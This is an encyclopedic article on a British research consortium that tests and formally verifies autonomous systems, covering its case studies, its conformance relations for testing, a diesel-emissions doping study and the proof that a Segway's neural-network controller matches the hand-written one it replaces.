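# The UKRI Verifiability Node: Testing and Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems That Learn

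## How the Verifiability Node was set up and what it planned, 2020 to 2022

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability (the Verifiability Node) was a British research consortium on the testing and formal verification of autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them with little or no human control. Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive search, that a model of a system has a stated property. The node studied drones, care robots and the software that decides what they do next. Some of these systems contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules.

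UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, funded the Verifiability Node. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* describes a £33 million programme with six projects, called nodes, each on one aspect of trust: functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, security, trust itself, and verifiability. A central hub linked them. RoboStar's *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems* (2020), an announcement from a robot software group at the University of York, gives the Verifiability Node's share as £3 million.

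Mohammad Reza Mousavi led the node, which started in November 2020 while he was at the University of Leicester. He specialises in model-based testing, which uses a model of a system's intended behaviour to generate tests and judge their results. He had moved to King's College London by the time Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2022) described the project in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Through Verifiability*, an overview article for the IEEE magazine *Computer*. Papers give the grant number as EP/V026801/1 or EP/V026801/2, probably because the grant moved with him.

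The launch announcement listed five universities, but the overview article has authors from six. Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock at York worked on notations for describing robots. Rob Hierons led the work at Sheffield, which combined those notations with testing. According to their research group, the Autonomy and Verification Network, Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis at Manchester worked on high-level decisions, the kind that involve ethics or regulations. Rob Richardson and Bilal Kaddouh at Leeds contributed expertise in robotics, and Effie Lai-Chong Law at Durham contributed expertise in human-computer interaction.

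The node's end date is less clear. *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability*, a project listing from Aarhus University, one of the partners, gives a duration of 42 months, which would mean the node ended in April 2024. For the sister node in security, Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* also gives April 2024, but Lancaster University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Security Node* gives October 2024, so some nodes may have had extensions. Papers acknowledging the Verifiability grant kept appearing after both dates, including *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, in November 2024.

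### Models, traces and kinds of evidence

A *model* is a simplified description of a system, precise enough for a computer to analyse. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, a firefighting drone must never start its pump before it has found a fire. A *trace* is a record of the system's inputs or outputs over time, such as "take off, fire found, pump on". The trace "take off, pump on" breaks the drone's specification because the pump starts before a fire is found.

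A proof covers every behaviour of the model, including those nobody thought of, but it applies to the real drone only as far as the drone matches the model. Testing works on the drone itself or on a simulation of it, and covers only the runs somebody tried. Runtime verification checks the system against its specification while it runs. It doesn't require predicting what the world will do, but a violation may already be under way when it is detected. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), from a NASA project on unmanned aircraft, describes runtime verification as useful for safety-critical systems too complex to verify formally or test fully.

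Much of the node's work rests on CSP, short for Communicating Sequential Processes, a mathematical language for systems that interact by exchanging events. In its simplest form a CSP process amounts to the set of traces it can produce. An implementation then meets a specification if all of its traces are also traces of the specification:

$$\text{traces}(\text{implementation}) \subseteq \text{traces}(\text{specification})$$

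A program can check this by exhaustive search if both processes have finitely many states.

Few roboticists write CSP; they draw state machines, in which boxes show what the robot is doing ("searching", "spraying") and arrows show the events that move it from one to the next. RoboChart is a state-machine notation that gives every diagram a mathematical meaning in CSP, so questions about a diagram can be posed as questions about a CSP process. RoboChart is older than the node. RoboStar began its work under an earlier grant called RoboCalc, and *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) acknowledges RoboCalc and two other projects as funders, but not the node.

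All of this assumes that a specification comes first, that a programmer writes code to meet it and that testers derive their tests from the same document. Learned components break each of these assumptions. Developers supply examples and a score to optimise, and training sets the numbers inside the network, so no line of code corresponds to a requirement. Often there is no requirement either, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a fire. Tests also provide weaker evidence. With a hand-written rule, a tester can argue that one input represents all the others that take the same path through the program. A network does not provide such a grouping automatically, and a slightly different image may get a different answer.

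One advantage of neural controllers, according to Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024), is that they can map raw sensor data directly to control outputs without separately estimating the robot's state. Without that estimate, such as the distance to a wall, a verifier has one less thing to check. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that several node members attended, describes a trade-off between symbolic methods such as explicit rules, which are often easier to verify, and learned methods, which usually scale better.

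### Reliability and "beneficiality"

The overview article begins by defining trust as the belief that a system will help its user reach a goal, particularly when things are uncertain and risky. For an ordinary cyber-physical system, in which software controls a physical process such as a car engine, trust depends mostly on reliability, because the designers settled the system's purpose in advance and the remaining question is whether it works.

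Mousavi and colleagues argue that once a machine chooses its own actions, users also need to know why it acts as it does and whether its decisions are for their benefit. They call this "beneficiality", a term from a 2021 book chapter by Raja Chatila and others, including Fisher. Their example is the robot in the film *The Terminator*. Nobody wants a robot with sinister intent to be reliable, so reliability is worth having only if the robot is also beneficial. Another example is a product that secretly pollutes more than the law allows, which may work well but still not deserve its owner's trust.

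The article then argues that confidence in software depends on how strongly one can verify it, so one should try to verify both reliability and beneficiality. This is the weakest part of the argument, because specifications of reliability are hard to write but familiar, whereas the article has no formal definition of beneficiality. The early results it cites replace beneficiality with something easier to check, such as the rules for road junctions or a stated set of ethical principles. This is sensible, but it shows only that a machine follows a rule, and somebody still has to establish that the rule serves the user. The approach also suits the programs the Manchester group works with better than it suits neural networks. Those programs hold their beliefs and goals as explicit data, so a checker can look up why the program chose an action, while a neural network has no such data to look up.

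The case for combining techniques is stronger. An autonomous system's decisions may be coded in advance, emerge from feedback with the environment, or follow from the system's own goals in a changing context, and a method that suits one of these may be useless for another. Dennis describes one combination in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. Model checking, an exhaustive search through a model's states, can verify the choices of a decision-making program, but only under assumptions about its surroundings, so runtime monitors are needed to check those assumptions in the field.

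Farrell and colleagues describe an older example from Bristol, in which a robot hands a table leg to a person. The researchers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and results from each led them to correct the models or requirements of the others.

These pieces of evidence concern different objects. A proof is about a diagram, and a test is about a robot in a lab on one occasion. Combining them requires an account of how the diagram relates to the robot, which the node planned to provide.

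### The work plan

The plan had eight work packages and two strands running across them, in three areas.

| Area | Parts of the plan |
|---|---|
| Foundations | 1: models and concepts; 2: unifying framework; 3: compositions and transitions |
| Verification techniques | 5: cyber-physical systems (software and control); 6: sub-symbolic AI (adaptivity and learning); 7: symbolic AI (intentionality, policies and ethics) |
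| Bridging the gap to real systems | 4: physical platforms; 8: users; Strand 1: case studies; Strand 2: engagement |

The node planned to relate its different kinds of evidence through its work on foundations. Mousavi and colleagues rule out a single modelling language. Specialists would keep their own notations, and a shared mathematical theory, Unifying Theories of Programming, would connect them. Each specialist would then receive verdicts reached in the common framework in the terms of their own model.

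Learning had its own package, number 6, separate from the one on intentions and ethics. The "reality gap" in packages 4 and 8 is the difference between what holds in a model or simulator and what happens with real hardware and people. For example, Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for removing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation until physical tests exposed the limits of the hardware.

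By 2022 the node had reported a first generation of languages for stating properties and operating conditions, a composition of several models of the dressing robot, and algorithms for monitoring systems as they run. Matt Windsor, a York researcher on the node, worked on one of the property languages, RoboCert, according to the SEI Summer School. The node also listed an implementation of the shared theory in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, but this was not new. The overview cites a 2016 paper for it, four years before the grant.

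The engagement strand ran a series of online seminars called the Verifiability Talks. An unofficial copy of the Node's website lists talks up to number 56, including number 52 on the formal specification of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and number 53 on neural network verification. The copy also includes an announcement of the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, in 2023.

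### The drone and the dressing robot

Two shared case studies were meant to bring the packages together. One was a drone that searches the wall of a building for a fire, flies close and sprays the fire with water. Farrell and colleagues describe a DJI M600 airframe with a depth camera, a thermal camera, a water pump and a nozzle that turns on two axes. A small Arduino board, separate from the main onboard computer, runs the pump and nozzle. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes the software of a fire-inspection drone on the same type of airframe. A fire detector passes what it finds to a flight planner, and a third module aims the spray.

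The team modelled the firefighting drone in RoboChart and in RoboSim, a companion notation for simulations, and generated a simulated version from the models. They used search algorithms to look for useful tests, and conformance testing to compare the drone's observed behaviour with its expected behaviour. The remaining problems, mostly to do with learned components, were uncertain perception, assurance for sensing that uses machine learning, and permission to fly.

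The other case study was a robot arm that helps a person with limited movement into a jacket. Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, first measured how a human does it. In 28 trials, seven healthy volunteers held their left arms in four postures typical of spasticity after a stroke while an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve on with a force-sensing handle. The researchers used these measurements to set force limits for the robot. Up to 15 newtons is normal, 15 to 35 may be a snag, and above 35 the robot pauses and offers the user a choice through a chatbot: help, let the robot try to free the sleeve, or stop. Because the limits come from healthy people, the researchers expect to adjust them for older users and stroke patients.

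A second paper adds a layer of reasoning on top. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, acknowledge both the Verifiability and the Resilience nodes. Their model has ten states, among them "potential snag", "snag mitigated" and "abort task", and the arrows between states carry probabilities that nobody knows in advance. One requirement reads

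$$P_{<0.1}[F\; s=8]$$

that is, the probability of eventually ($F$) reaching state 8, where the robot gives up, must be below 10%. Another asks that dressing succeed at least 90% of the time. Before the robot starts, a model checker turns each requirement into an algebraic formula in the unknown probabilities. While the robot works, observations update the estimate of each probability:

$$p^{(k)} = \frac{c_0}{c_0+k}\,p^{(0)} + \frac{k}{c_0+k}\cdot\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} w_l\,x^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} w_l}$$

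Here $p^{(0)}$ is the initial guess, $c_0$ is how many observations that guess counts as, $x^{(l)}$ records whether the transition happened at observation $l$, and the weights $w_l$ are larger for recent observations. Suppose the initial guess for the probability of a snag is 0.2 and counts as ten observations. If ten real observations then have a weighted average of 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.35. The software puts the new estimate into the formula, so it doesn't need to run a model checker while the robot is dressing someone. If the result breaks a limit, the robot slows down, eases its force or stops.

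On a small scale, this work combines proof and monitoring as the overview article called for, but it has gaps. The tools produce formulas only for the chance of reaching a state, so the paper approximates costs by multiplying that chance by a fixed number and relies on simulation for the requirement to finish in time. The physical trials tested the force limits and the chatbot, while the evaluation of the upper layer used the model.

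Work on the dressing task continued after the node's funding ended. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which had other funding, goes from hazard analysis to formal requirements for the same kind of robot.

### The verified autonomy store

The node's long-term aim was a "verified autonomy store". On its website, the node compared this to an app store and set a horizon of about ten years for the science behind it. A developer would submit a component, such as a fire detector or a route planner, and the store would admit it only after extensive checks. Buyers would receive the software with design models for the platforms and environments it suits, the properties it has, and the evidence for those properties.

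The store would also verify its models again whenever there were new algorithms, platforms or environments, and would re-verify any component that had adapted or gained functions. Results from field tests would be added to the store. It would check how components work together, as well as properties of the whole system that no single part has.

Mousavi and colleagues wanted the store to cut the "prohibitively high costs" of ad hoc verification, in which each project assembles its evidence from scratch. This depends on being able to reuse evidence in new settings. If a fire detector comes with a proof that assumes one thermal camera, a buyer with a different camera has to know which parts of the proof still hold. Learned components make this harder, because retraining can change a network's behaviour everywhere at once, making it unclear what stays the same after an update.

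Nobody appears to have built the store. The node promised only research "to enable the possibility" of one in the overview article, and the ten years have not yet passed. The programme exhibited its results in London in March 2024. The catalogue, TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), listed a stand called "Verified Autonomy" that offered a unifying framework for verification, without mentioning a store. The node's website had four separate tools to download: HyConf for testing cyber-physical systems, RoboTool for drawing and analysing RoboChart models, MCAPL for checking decision-making programs, and ROSMonitoring for monitoring robots as they run.

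## Testing physical systems and robots against models, 2020 to 2025

The trace comparison used with CSP works for events such as "pump on", which either happen or don't, but not for measurements such as speeds, temperatures and joint angles. If a model predicts that a robot arm reaches 30 degrees at 5.0 seconds, a good arm might reach 29.8 degrees at 5.1 seconds. Sensors are noisy and motors respond a little late, so almost every real machine would fail an exact comparison. Testers therefore need a definition of "close enough", known as a conformance relation.

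### Three conformance relations

*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020), which acknowledges the node's grant, uses three such relations. All three have a tolerance $\epsilon$ for values, and two also have a tolerance $\tau$ for time. Below, $\mu_1(t)$ and $\mu_2(t)$ are the values of two signals at time $t$, and $d$ is the distance between values.

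Trace conformance compares the signals at the same instant. Both signals must cover the same times, and at every time $t$

$$d(\mu_1(t),\mu_2(t)) \le \epsilon$$

Hybrid conformance lets the tester look slightly earlier or later for a match. For every time $t_1$ in the first signal there must be some time $t_2$ in the second with

$$|t_2-t_1| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad d(\mu_1(t_1),\mu_2(t_2)) \le \epsilon$$

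and the same must hold with the signals swapped.

Skorokhod conformance also keeps things in order. It requires one function $r$, a "retiming", that stretches and squeezes the first signal's timeline onto the second's without gaps and without ever running backwards. For every $t$

$$|r(t)-t| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad d(\mu_1(t),\mu_2(r(t))) \le \epsilon$$

For signals recorded over a continuous stretch of time, trace conformance implies Skorokhod conformance, because $r$ can map every moment to itself. Skorokhod conformance implies hybrid conformance, because $r$ maps each moment to a nearby matching one. Neither implication holds in reverse.

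Suppose a model's output steps from 0 to 1 at 5.0 seconds, the real system's output makes the same step at 5.5 seconds, and both recordings last ten seconds. For half a second the signals differ by 1, so trace conformance fails for any $\epsilon$ below 1. With $\tau = 0.5$ the signals are hybrid conformant even if $\epsilon = 0$. At 5.0 seconds, for example, the model's value is 1, and the real signal has that value half a second later. They are Skorokhod conformant too, because $r$ can stretch the first 5 seconds to 5.5 and squeeze the remaining 5 into 4.5. With $\tau = 0.4$ both relations fail, because the real signal is still 0 at 5.4 seconds.

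Suppose the model produces a short pulse of height 1 at 5.0 seconds and a short pulse of height 2 at 5.3 seconds, and the real system produces them in the opposite order. With $\tau = 0.5$, the signals are hybrid conformant because every value in one has an equal value within 0.5 seconds in the other. They aren't Skorokhod conformant unless $\epsilon$ is at least 1, because no retiming that preserves order can swap the pulses. If the pulses meant "close the gripper" and "lift", only Skorokhod conformance would detect the error.

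HyConf, one of the tools on the node's website, automates tests of hybrid conformance. It generates inputs from a model, applies them to the system and checks whether the outputs agree within the chosen tolerances. Hugo Araujo, Mousavi and others published a method for this kind of testing in 2018, before the node existed.

### Doping and cleanness

Biewer and colleagues mainly apply their work to detecting doping, which they define as an intentional intervention that changes a system's normal behaviour against the interests of its users or of society. Examples include a phone that rejects other companies' chargers and a car that cleans its exhaust properly only when it detects an emissions test.

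A system is clean if it isn't doped. To make this testable, the researchers require that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. For any two inputs and any time $t$,

$$\text{inputs conform at every moment up to } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{outputs conform up to } t$$

Checking this doesn't require a model of the engine or access to its code, only two runs to compare. The definition leaves open which conformance relations to use for inputs and outputs. A looser output relation makes the test easier to pass, while a looser input relation makes it harder, because more pairs of runs count as having similar inputs and the system has to produce similar outputs for all of them.

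An earlier definition, robust cleanness, used trace conformance for both inputs and outputs, which leaves a loophole when a human drives the car. A driver who brakes a second late can be far from the target speed at that moment, so the inputs no longer conform and the car passes "trivially", as the paper puts it, whatever its emissions.

### The diesel tests

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), the emissions test that cars were built to pass, prescribes a speed for every moment of a 1,180-second drive. It repeats an urban pattern four times and ends with a faster section. Before the test, the driver runs the faster section three times and lets the car cool for 6 to 36 hours. Software can easily recognise the test because this routine is fixed.

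In November 2020 the researchers put a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre diesel engine on a chassis dynamometer, a test bench whose rollers let a car drive in place. Equipment at the exhaust pipe measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), and the car's diagnostic port supplied its speed. A human drove each test cycle twice.

The car averaged 182 mg of NOx per kilometre over the two runs of the official standard cycle, more than twice the legal limit of 80 mg/km and about three times the 60.8 mg/km on its certificate. It was three years old, and the study doesn't look further into the cause.

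The researchers then drove three variations. One permuted the three driving phases within each urban section and left the faster section alone. Another consisted of two standard cycles in a row, with a separate measurement for each half. The last added a gentle wave to the standard speed:

$$\max\{0,\ \text{NEDC}(t) + 5\sin(0.5t)\}$$

Each test has a "contract" that sets the conformance relations and thresholds. A run counts only if its speed stays within 15 km/h of the standard cycle, after any retiming the contract allows. A counted run fails if its emissions differ from the baseline by more than 180 mg/km, which here means exceeding 362 mg/km. The table gives the verdicts with no tolerance for the driver's timing, then the timing tolerance at which each excluded run would count.

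| Run | NOx (mg/km) | Above baseline | Largest speed error (km/h) | Verdict with no time tolerance | Verdict with time tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted, 1 | 392 | 210 | 16 | Trivial pass | Fail at 3 s |
| Permuted, 2 | 316 | 134 | 11 | Pass | Pass |
| Doubled, 1 (second half) | 382 | 200 | 15 | Fail | Fail |
| Doubled, 2 (second half) | 408 | 226 | 25 | Trivial pass | Fail at 2 s |
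| Sine wave, 1 | 483 | 301 | 18 | Trivial pass | Fail at 2 s |
| Sine wave, 2 | 632 | 450 | 13 | Fail | Fail |

With the same drive and exhaust measurements, the car passes or fails the first permuted run depending on the conformance relation. The contract used in the table allows only the reordering the researchers had designed. The driver deviated from it by as much as 16 km/h, so the run didn't count and the car passed. A second contract allows any reordering of the standard cycle. The run matches the standard cycle to within 3 km/h under that contract, so it counts, and the car fails at 392 mg/km.

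For each second of one drive, a program finds the closest speed in the other drive within $\tau$ seconds, which adds time tolerance to the comparison. The largest speed difference among these matches, checked in both directions, is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which the drives are hybrid conformant. For the first sine-wave run, this $\epsilon$ falls from 18 km/h with no time tolerance to 15 km/h at two seconds and 9 km/h at five seconds, so much of the apparent speed error came from timing. With up to three seconds of tolerance, all six runs count and five fail.

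The researchers argue that physics doesn't explain these results. In the permuted runs, the extra emissions came mostly in the faster section, which nobody had changed. In the doubled runs, the engine was already hot at the start of the second half. Exhaust cleaning generally works better with a hot engine, yet emissions rose from 229 to 382 mg/km in one run and from 207 to 408 in the other. A timer set to 1,180 seconds could produce this effect. For the sine-wave runs, they concede that frequent acceleration could raise emissions somewhat, but consider increases of 2.7 and 3.5 times too large for a trustworthy system.

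The doubled cycle is probably the best evidence, because both runs departed from the physical expectation in the same direction. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Two runs give little information about normal variation, and the two sine-wave runs differ by 149 mg/km, almost as much as the 180 mg/km threshold. The exhaust system also regenerates at times that look random from outside. The researchers therefore compare totals over a whole cycle, but they can't rule out that a regeneration affected one of the totals.

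The thresholds of 15 km/h and 180 mg/km are also a matter of choice, since they come from earlier research on doping and not from a regulation. The researchers consider them generous to manufacturers, but the first permuted run and the first doubled run exceed the output threshold by only 30 and 20 mg/km. The researchers also worked out the time tolerances from the recorded drives. A regulator would have to fix these tolerances in advance, or a manufacturer could dispute any that turned a pass into a fail.

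Finally, doping is intentional by definition, and exhaust measurements can't establish intent. The tests show that this car behaved very differently on cycles close to the official one, but showing why would require examining the engine software.

### Testing robots from CSP models

Tolerances help with continuous signals, but much of a robot's software handles separate events, which are difficult to test because the tester controls only some of them. In standard CSP, an event happens only when both sides are ready for it. A tester can choose whether to give a drone the input "take off", but can't stop the drone from producing the output "land".

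This matters because CSP distinguishes processes partly by what they refuse to do. A tester observes a refusal by offering some events and seeing that nothing happens. If the drone is about to produce an output, something will happen whatever the tester offers, so the tester can observe refusals only when the system is *quiescent*, meaning it has no output or internal step ready and is waiting for input. A conformance relation that relies on refusals in other states makes distinctions that no test could detect.

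*Inputs and outputs in CSP* (Cavalcanti, Hierons and Nogueira, 2020) developed a testing theory that separates inputs from outputs but has no notion of time. *Testing using CSP models* (Baxter, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) added time by using tock-CSP, a version of CSP in which an event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. An observation is a sequence of inputs, outputs, tocks and refusals. RoboChart diagrams already have a meaning in tock-CSP, so the theory also applies to them.

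One of their examples is a rescue drone that must land within one time unit of finding its target:

$$\textit{found} \rightarrow ((\textit{land} \rightarrow \textit{Skip}) \blacktriangleright 1)\,;\ \textit{Stop}$$

Here $\blacktriangleright 1$ is the deadline, *Skip* means finishing successfully and *Stop* means doing nothing more. The tests are negative, meaning each one looks for a behaviour the specification forbids. If "found" is an input and "land" is an output, one forbidden behaviour is "found, tock, tock". The tester sends "found", and the drone fails if two time units pass without a landing.

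Baxter and colleagues define a set of such tests and prove that it is exhaustive, meaning that every faulty system fails at least one test. The proof assumes that some tock-CSP process, unknown to the tester, describes the real system's behaviour, and that repeating a test some number of times, $k$, reveals everything the system might do in response. The theory doesn't give a value for $k$, so testers have to choose one using knowledge of the application or an argument about probabilities. A system that runs indefinitely can go wrong after any number of steps, so an exhaustive set is usually infinite and testers can run only part of it.

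The theory also connects testing with proof. Many testers use a relation called ioco, short for input-output conformance. It requires that after any sequence of events in the specification, the implementation produces only outputs that the specification allows at that point, with silence counting as an output. Developers who work by proof use refinement, in which each more detailed design must keep to the behaviour of the previous one. Baxter and colleagues show that their timed refinement is stronger than a timed version of ioco. So if a developer proves that a design refines its specification, a system that behaves like the design will pass the tests, and a failed test points to a real mistake in development. This is one example of combining techniques in the way the node set out to justify.

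A tester can't wait forever to be sure that no output is coming, so engineers set a time-out. *Time for Quiescence* (Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues, 2025) gives this practice a formal basis. It converts an untimed model into a timed one with a single clock that restarts at every visible event. Outputs must arrive before the clock reaches a bound $M$, and at exactly $M$ the tester declares the system silent. The paper proves that an implementation conforms to the untimed model exactly when its timed version conforms to the timed model. The tests and verdicts also match. Engineers can therefore keep their simpler untimed models, but they still have to choose $M$ well, because the tester will wrongly record silence if a robot sometimes answers after $M$.

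### Cheaper tests and learned models

Returning a system to a known state between tests takes time, and switching it off and on may be slow or impossible. Testers can instead use a *synchronising sequence*, a series of inputs that brings the system to the same state whatever state it starts in. Short sequences are better because testers use them repeatedly, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

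*Efficient state synchronisation in model-based testing through reinforcement learning* (Türker, Hierons and colleagues, 2021) trains a program to find short input sequences that bring a system to a known state, whatever state it started in. Mousavi and colleagues list this among the node's early results. The program keeps track of the set of states the system might be in, tries inputs, and learns how useful each input is for a given set. The standard method, Q-learning, would store these values in a table with a row for every possible set, or $2^n$ rows for a system with $n$ states. Türker and colleagues use a graph that grows only when the program meets a new set.

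In their experiments the program was up to 1,000 times faster than the best sequential algorithm and handled models up to 256 times larger. One industrial model, of the software that manages engine status in Océ printers, has 3,410 states and 77 inputs. The program found a sequence for it in under a second, while the other methods had not finished after an hour. *Accelerating finite state machine-based testing using reinforcement learning* (Turker, Hierons and El-Fakih, 2024) extended the approach to sequences that identify which state a system is in.

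This is a fairly safe use of machine learning in verification. Nobody has to trust the learned program, because a simple check on the model shows whether a proposed sequence works. However, a faulty system may not follow its model, so the sequence could leave it in the wrong state.

All of these methods need a model, and many systems don't have one. A program can learn a model by sending inputs to an existing system and recording the outputs, but this takes much more work when a company sells dozens of variants of a product. Mousavi and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Carlos Damasceno, Mousavi and Adenilso Simão for learning one behavioural model of a product family from a sample of its products. A learned model describes what a system does, including its faults, so an expert has to check it before anyone uses it as a specification.

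### How roboticists test in practice

In 2023, Araujo, Mousavi and Mahsa Varshosaz reviewed research on testing and verifying robotic and autonomous systems. *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a 2026 survey by Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, compares research on robot testing with the international standards for software testing. The researchers narrowed 21,068 papers from a database search to 198 by title, abstract and content, then added 49 by hand, for a total of 247. The selection involved a lot of judgement. Two people who screened the same 60 titles agreed on only half of them.

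The largest group, 59 papers, was about test environments. Of these, 43 were about simulation and 13 about real-world testing. Only 26 papers dealt with the levels of testing, from single components up to the complete robot, and three of those were about unit tests, which check individual pieces of code and are routine elsewhere in software. Chur and colleagues describe robot testing as fragmented and often ad hoc.

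Under the standards, a test case includes an expected outcome, but according to the survey, expected behaviour is hard to specify for robots in open, changing surroundings. Conformance testing supplies that outcome when a model exists, and could also measure how closely a simulator matches the real robot. It doesn't help with the many robots that have no model, or whose models leave out the people and objects around them.

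## Proving properties of robot software that contains neural networks, 2023 to 2026

Conformance testing checks whether a machine stays close enough to its model. Node members at York used a similar tolerance to prove that a neural network can safely replace a hand-written part of a robot's software.

Several programs can already prove facts about a network alone, such as that its output stays below a limit for every input in some range. But a robot's behaviour may depend on all of its components, as Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock pointed out in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (2023). Even if the network computes sensible motor speeds, the robot can still misbehave if the surrounding code supplies an old sensor reading or sends the output to the wrong motor. Earlier work treated the surrounding code informally or ignored it. The York method puts the network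 and the code into one model, so that engineers can prove properties of both together.

The manuscript of the 2023 paper has no acknowledgements, but the follow-up, *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges the node's grant and several other funders.

### A network as a RoboChart controller

The method covers networks that have finished training, so their weights are fixed numbers. The networks are fully connected, meaning that each node receives the output of every node in the layer before. A node multiplies these values by its weights, adds a number called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. This last step is the ReLU function. For node $n$ in layer $l$, the output is

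$$a_{l,n} = \max\Big(0,\; b_{l,n} + \sum_i w_{l,n,i}\,a_{l-1,i}\Big)$$

where $w$ are the weights, $b$ is the bias and $a_{0,i}$ is the network's $i$-th input.

In RoboChart, a controller is a block that exchanges events with other blocks, and state machines normally define what it does. Attala and her co-authors added a kind of controller whose behaviour comes from a neural network's weights and biases. It receives numbers as input events and sends numbers as output events, as a conventional controller does, so an engineer can swap one for the other without redrawing the rest of the diagram.

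The new block also needs a meaning in CSP, like everything else in a RoboChart diagram. Each node becomes a small process that waits for values from the previous layer, calculates its sum and passes the result on. The nodes run in parallel, and the model hides the messages between them, so the rest of the software interacts only with the network's inputs and outputs. Parallel nodes can finish in many orders, which would complicate every proof. Attala and colleagues proved that the order doesn't affect the outputs, and then used a simpler model that computes one node at a time.

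The network's specification is the conventional controller it replaces. This avoids the usual difficulty of saying what a learned component should do, but only for networks that do a job somebody has already programmed. The researchers leave out perception networks, such as fire detectors, because no such specification is available.

The conventional controller must also be cyclic and memoryless. In each cycle it takes all its inputs, produces all its outputs and keeps no data for the next one. This rules out a standard PID controller, which corrects an error using the error's current size (P), accumulated total (I) and rate of change (D), because the accumulated total requires memory.

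### Allowing for small errors

A trained network only approximates the controller it replaces, so a proof that the two match exactly would fail. The 2025 paper defines conformance with a tolerance $\epsilon$ as

$$N \;\,\text{conf}(\epsilon, C)\;\, S \iff \text{Approx}(\epsilon, C, S) \sqsubseteq N$$

Here $N$ is the network, $S$ is the conventional controller and $C$ is the set of channels on which errors are acceptable. *Approx* loosens the specification by letting values on those channels vary by up to $\epsilon$. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means that the network must refine this looser specification, so it may do nothing the specification forbids. The network must still accept the same inputs as the controller and send its outputs at the same point in the cycle.

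If a conventional controller refines an earlier design, and a network conforms to the controller, the network also conforms to the earlier design with the same $\epsilon$. Engineers can therefore develop the software as usual and add the network at the end.

When one conformance step follows another, the errors add up. A network within 0.1 of a second network, which is itself within 0.1 of a controller, may be 0.2 away from that controller. Attala (2023) notes this limit in the doctoral thesis behind the method, *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, and adds that conformance is not compositional in general, so a result about one component does not automatically extend to a system that contains it.

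The proof uses Isabelle, the proof checker, to reason about events, and Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. Isabelle can deal with every possible real number at once. Given a network, ranges for its inputs and a condition on its outputs, Marabou either finds an input within those ranges that produces such an output or shows that none exists. In an earlier comparison by the same three researchers, Marabou proved a set of properties twice as fast as 13 other tools.

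A theorem connects the two. It shows that the network conforms to the controller if, for every input $x$,

$$|N(x) - S(x)| \le \epsilon$$

The events have disappeared from this condition, which leaves arithmetic that Marabou can check.

### The Segway

The worked example is the software of a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to keep itself upright. In every cycle the software reads how far the Segway is tilting and how fast the tilt is changing. A controller called AnglePID turns these into a correction:

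$$\text{correction} = P \times \text{tilt} + D \times \text{rate of change}$$

Despite its name, it has no accumulated term, so it counts as memoryless. The software adds this correction to the outputs of the speed and rotation controllers to set the motors.

In the original design one state machine called the three controllers in turn. The researchers first had to draw a version in which they run in parallel, so that AnglePID became a separate block, and showed that the two versions refine each other. They then replaced AnglePID with a network that has two inputs, one hidden node and one output node. Attala lists its three weights and two biases. Rounded, they give

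$$h = \max(0,\; 1.228x_1 + 0.133x_2 + 0.125), \qquad y = \max(0,\; 0.745h - 0.108)$$

where $x_1$ is the tilt and $x_2$ its rate of change, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a tilt of 0.5 and a rate of 0.2, $h$ is about 0.766 and the correction $y$ is about 0.463.

Three tools contributed results:

- FDR, a program that checks CSP models by exhaustive search, showed that the network and AnglePID refine each other. FDR cannot handle real numbers, so this applies only to a version of the network restricted to a small set of values.
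- Isabelle proved a property of the software with the original AnglePID. If $P$ is not zero, all the other controller constants are zero and the tilt is within the recoverable range, then the software sets both motors to $P$ times the tilt.
- Marabou supplied the error bound, which the 2025 paper reports as 0.085.

Attala and colleagues got this bound by dividing the range of each of the two inputs into 100 intervals, which makes 10,000 small squares. The controller's formula always increases with its inputs, so its lowest and highest values in a square are at two opposite corners. Marabou then searched each square for an input at which the network was more than $\epsilon$ above the lowest value or more than $\epsilon$ below the highest. If there is none, the network is within $\epsilon$ of the formula everywhere in the square, apart from a margin of one millionth that Marabou needs.

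The 2023 paper used the corners the other way round. Its check raised an alarm only if the network's output was more than $\epsilon$ below the lowest value or more than $\epsilon$ above the highest, so it could miss an error slightly larger than $\epsilon$. The later version catches such errors.

Given the bound, the motor property carries over to the software with the network, provided the tolerance is acceptable. $P$ and $D$ are adjustable constants in the conventional controller, but the network has learned to imitate only one setting of them. The property therefore carries over only for settings close to that one, a limitation the papers don't discuss.

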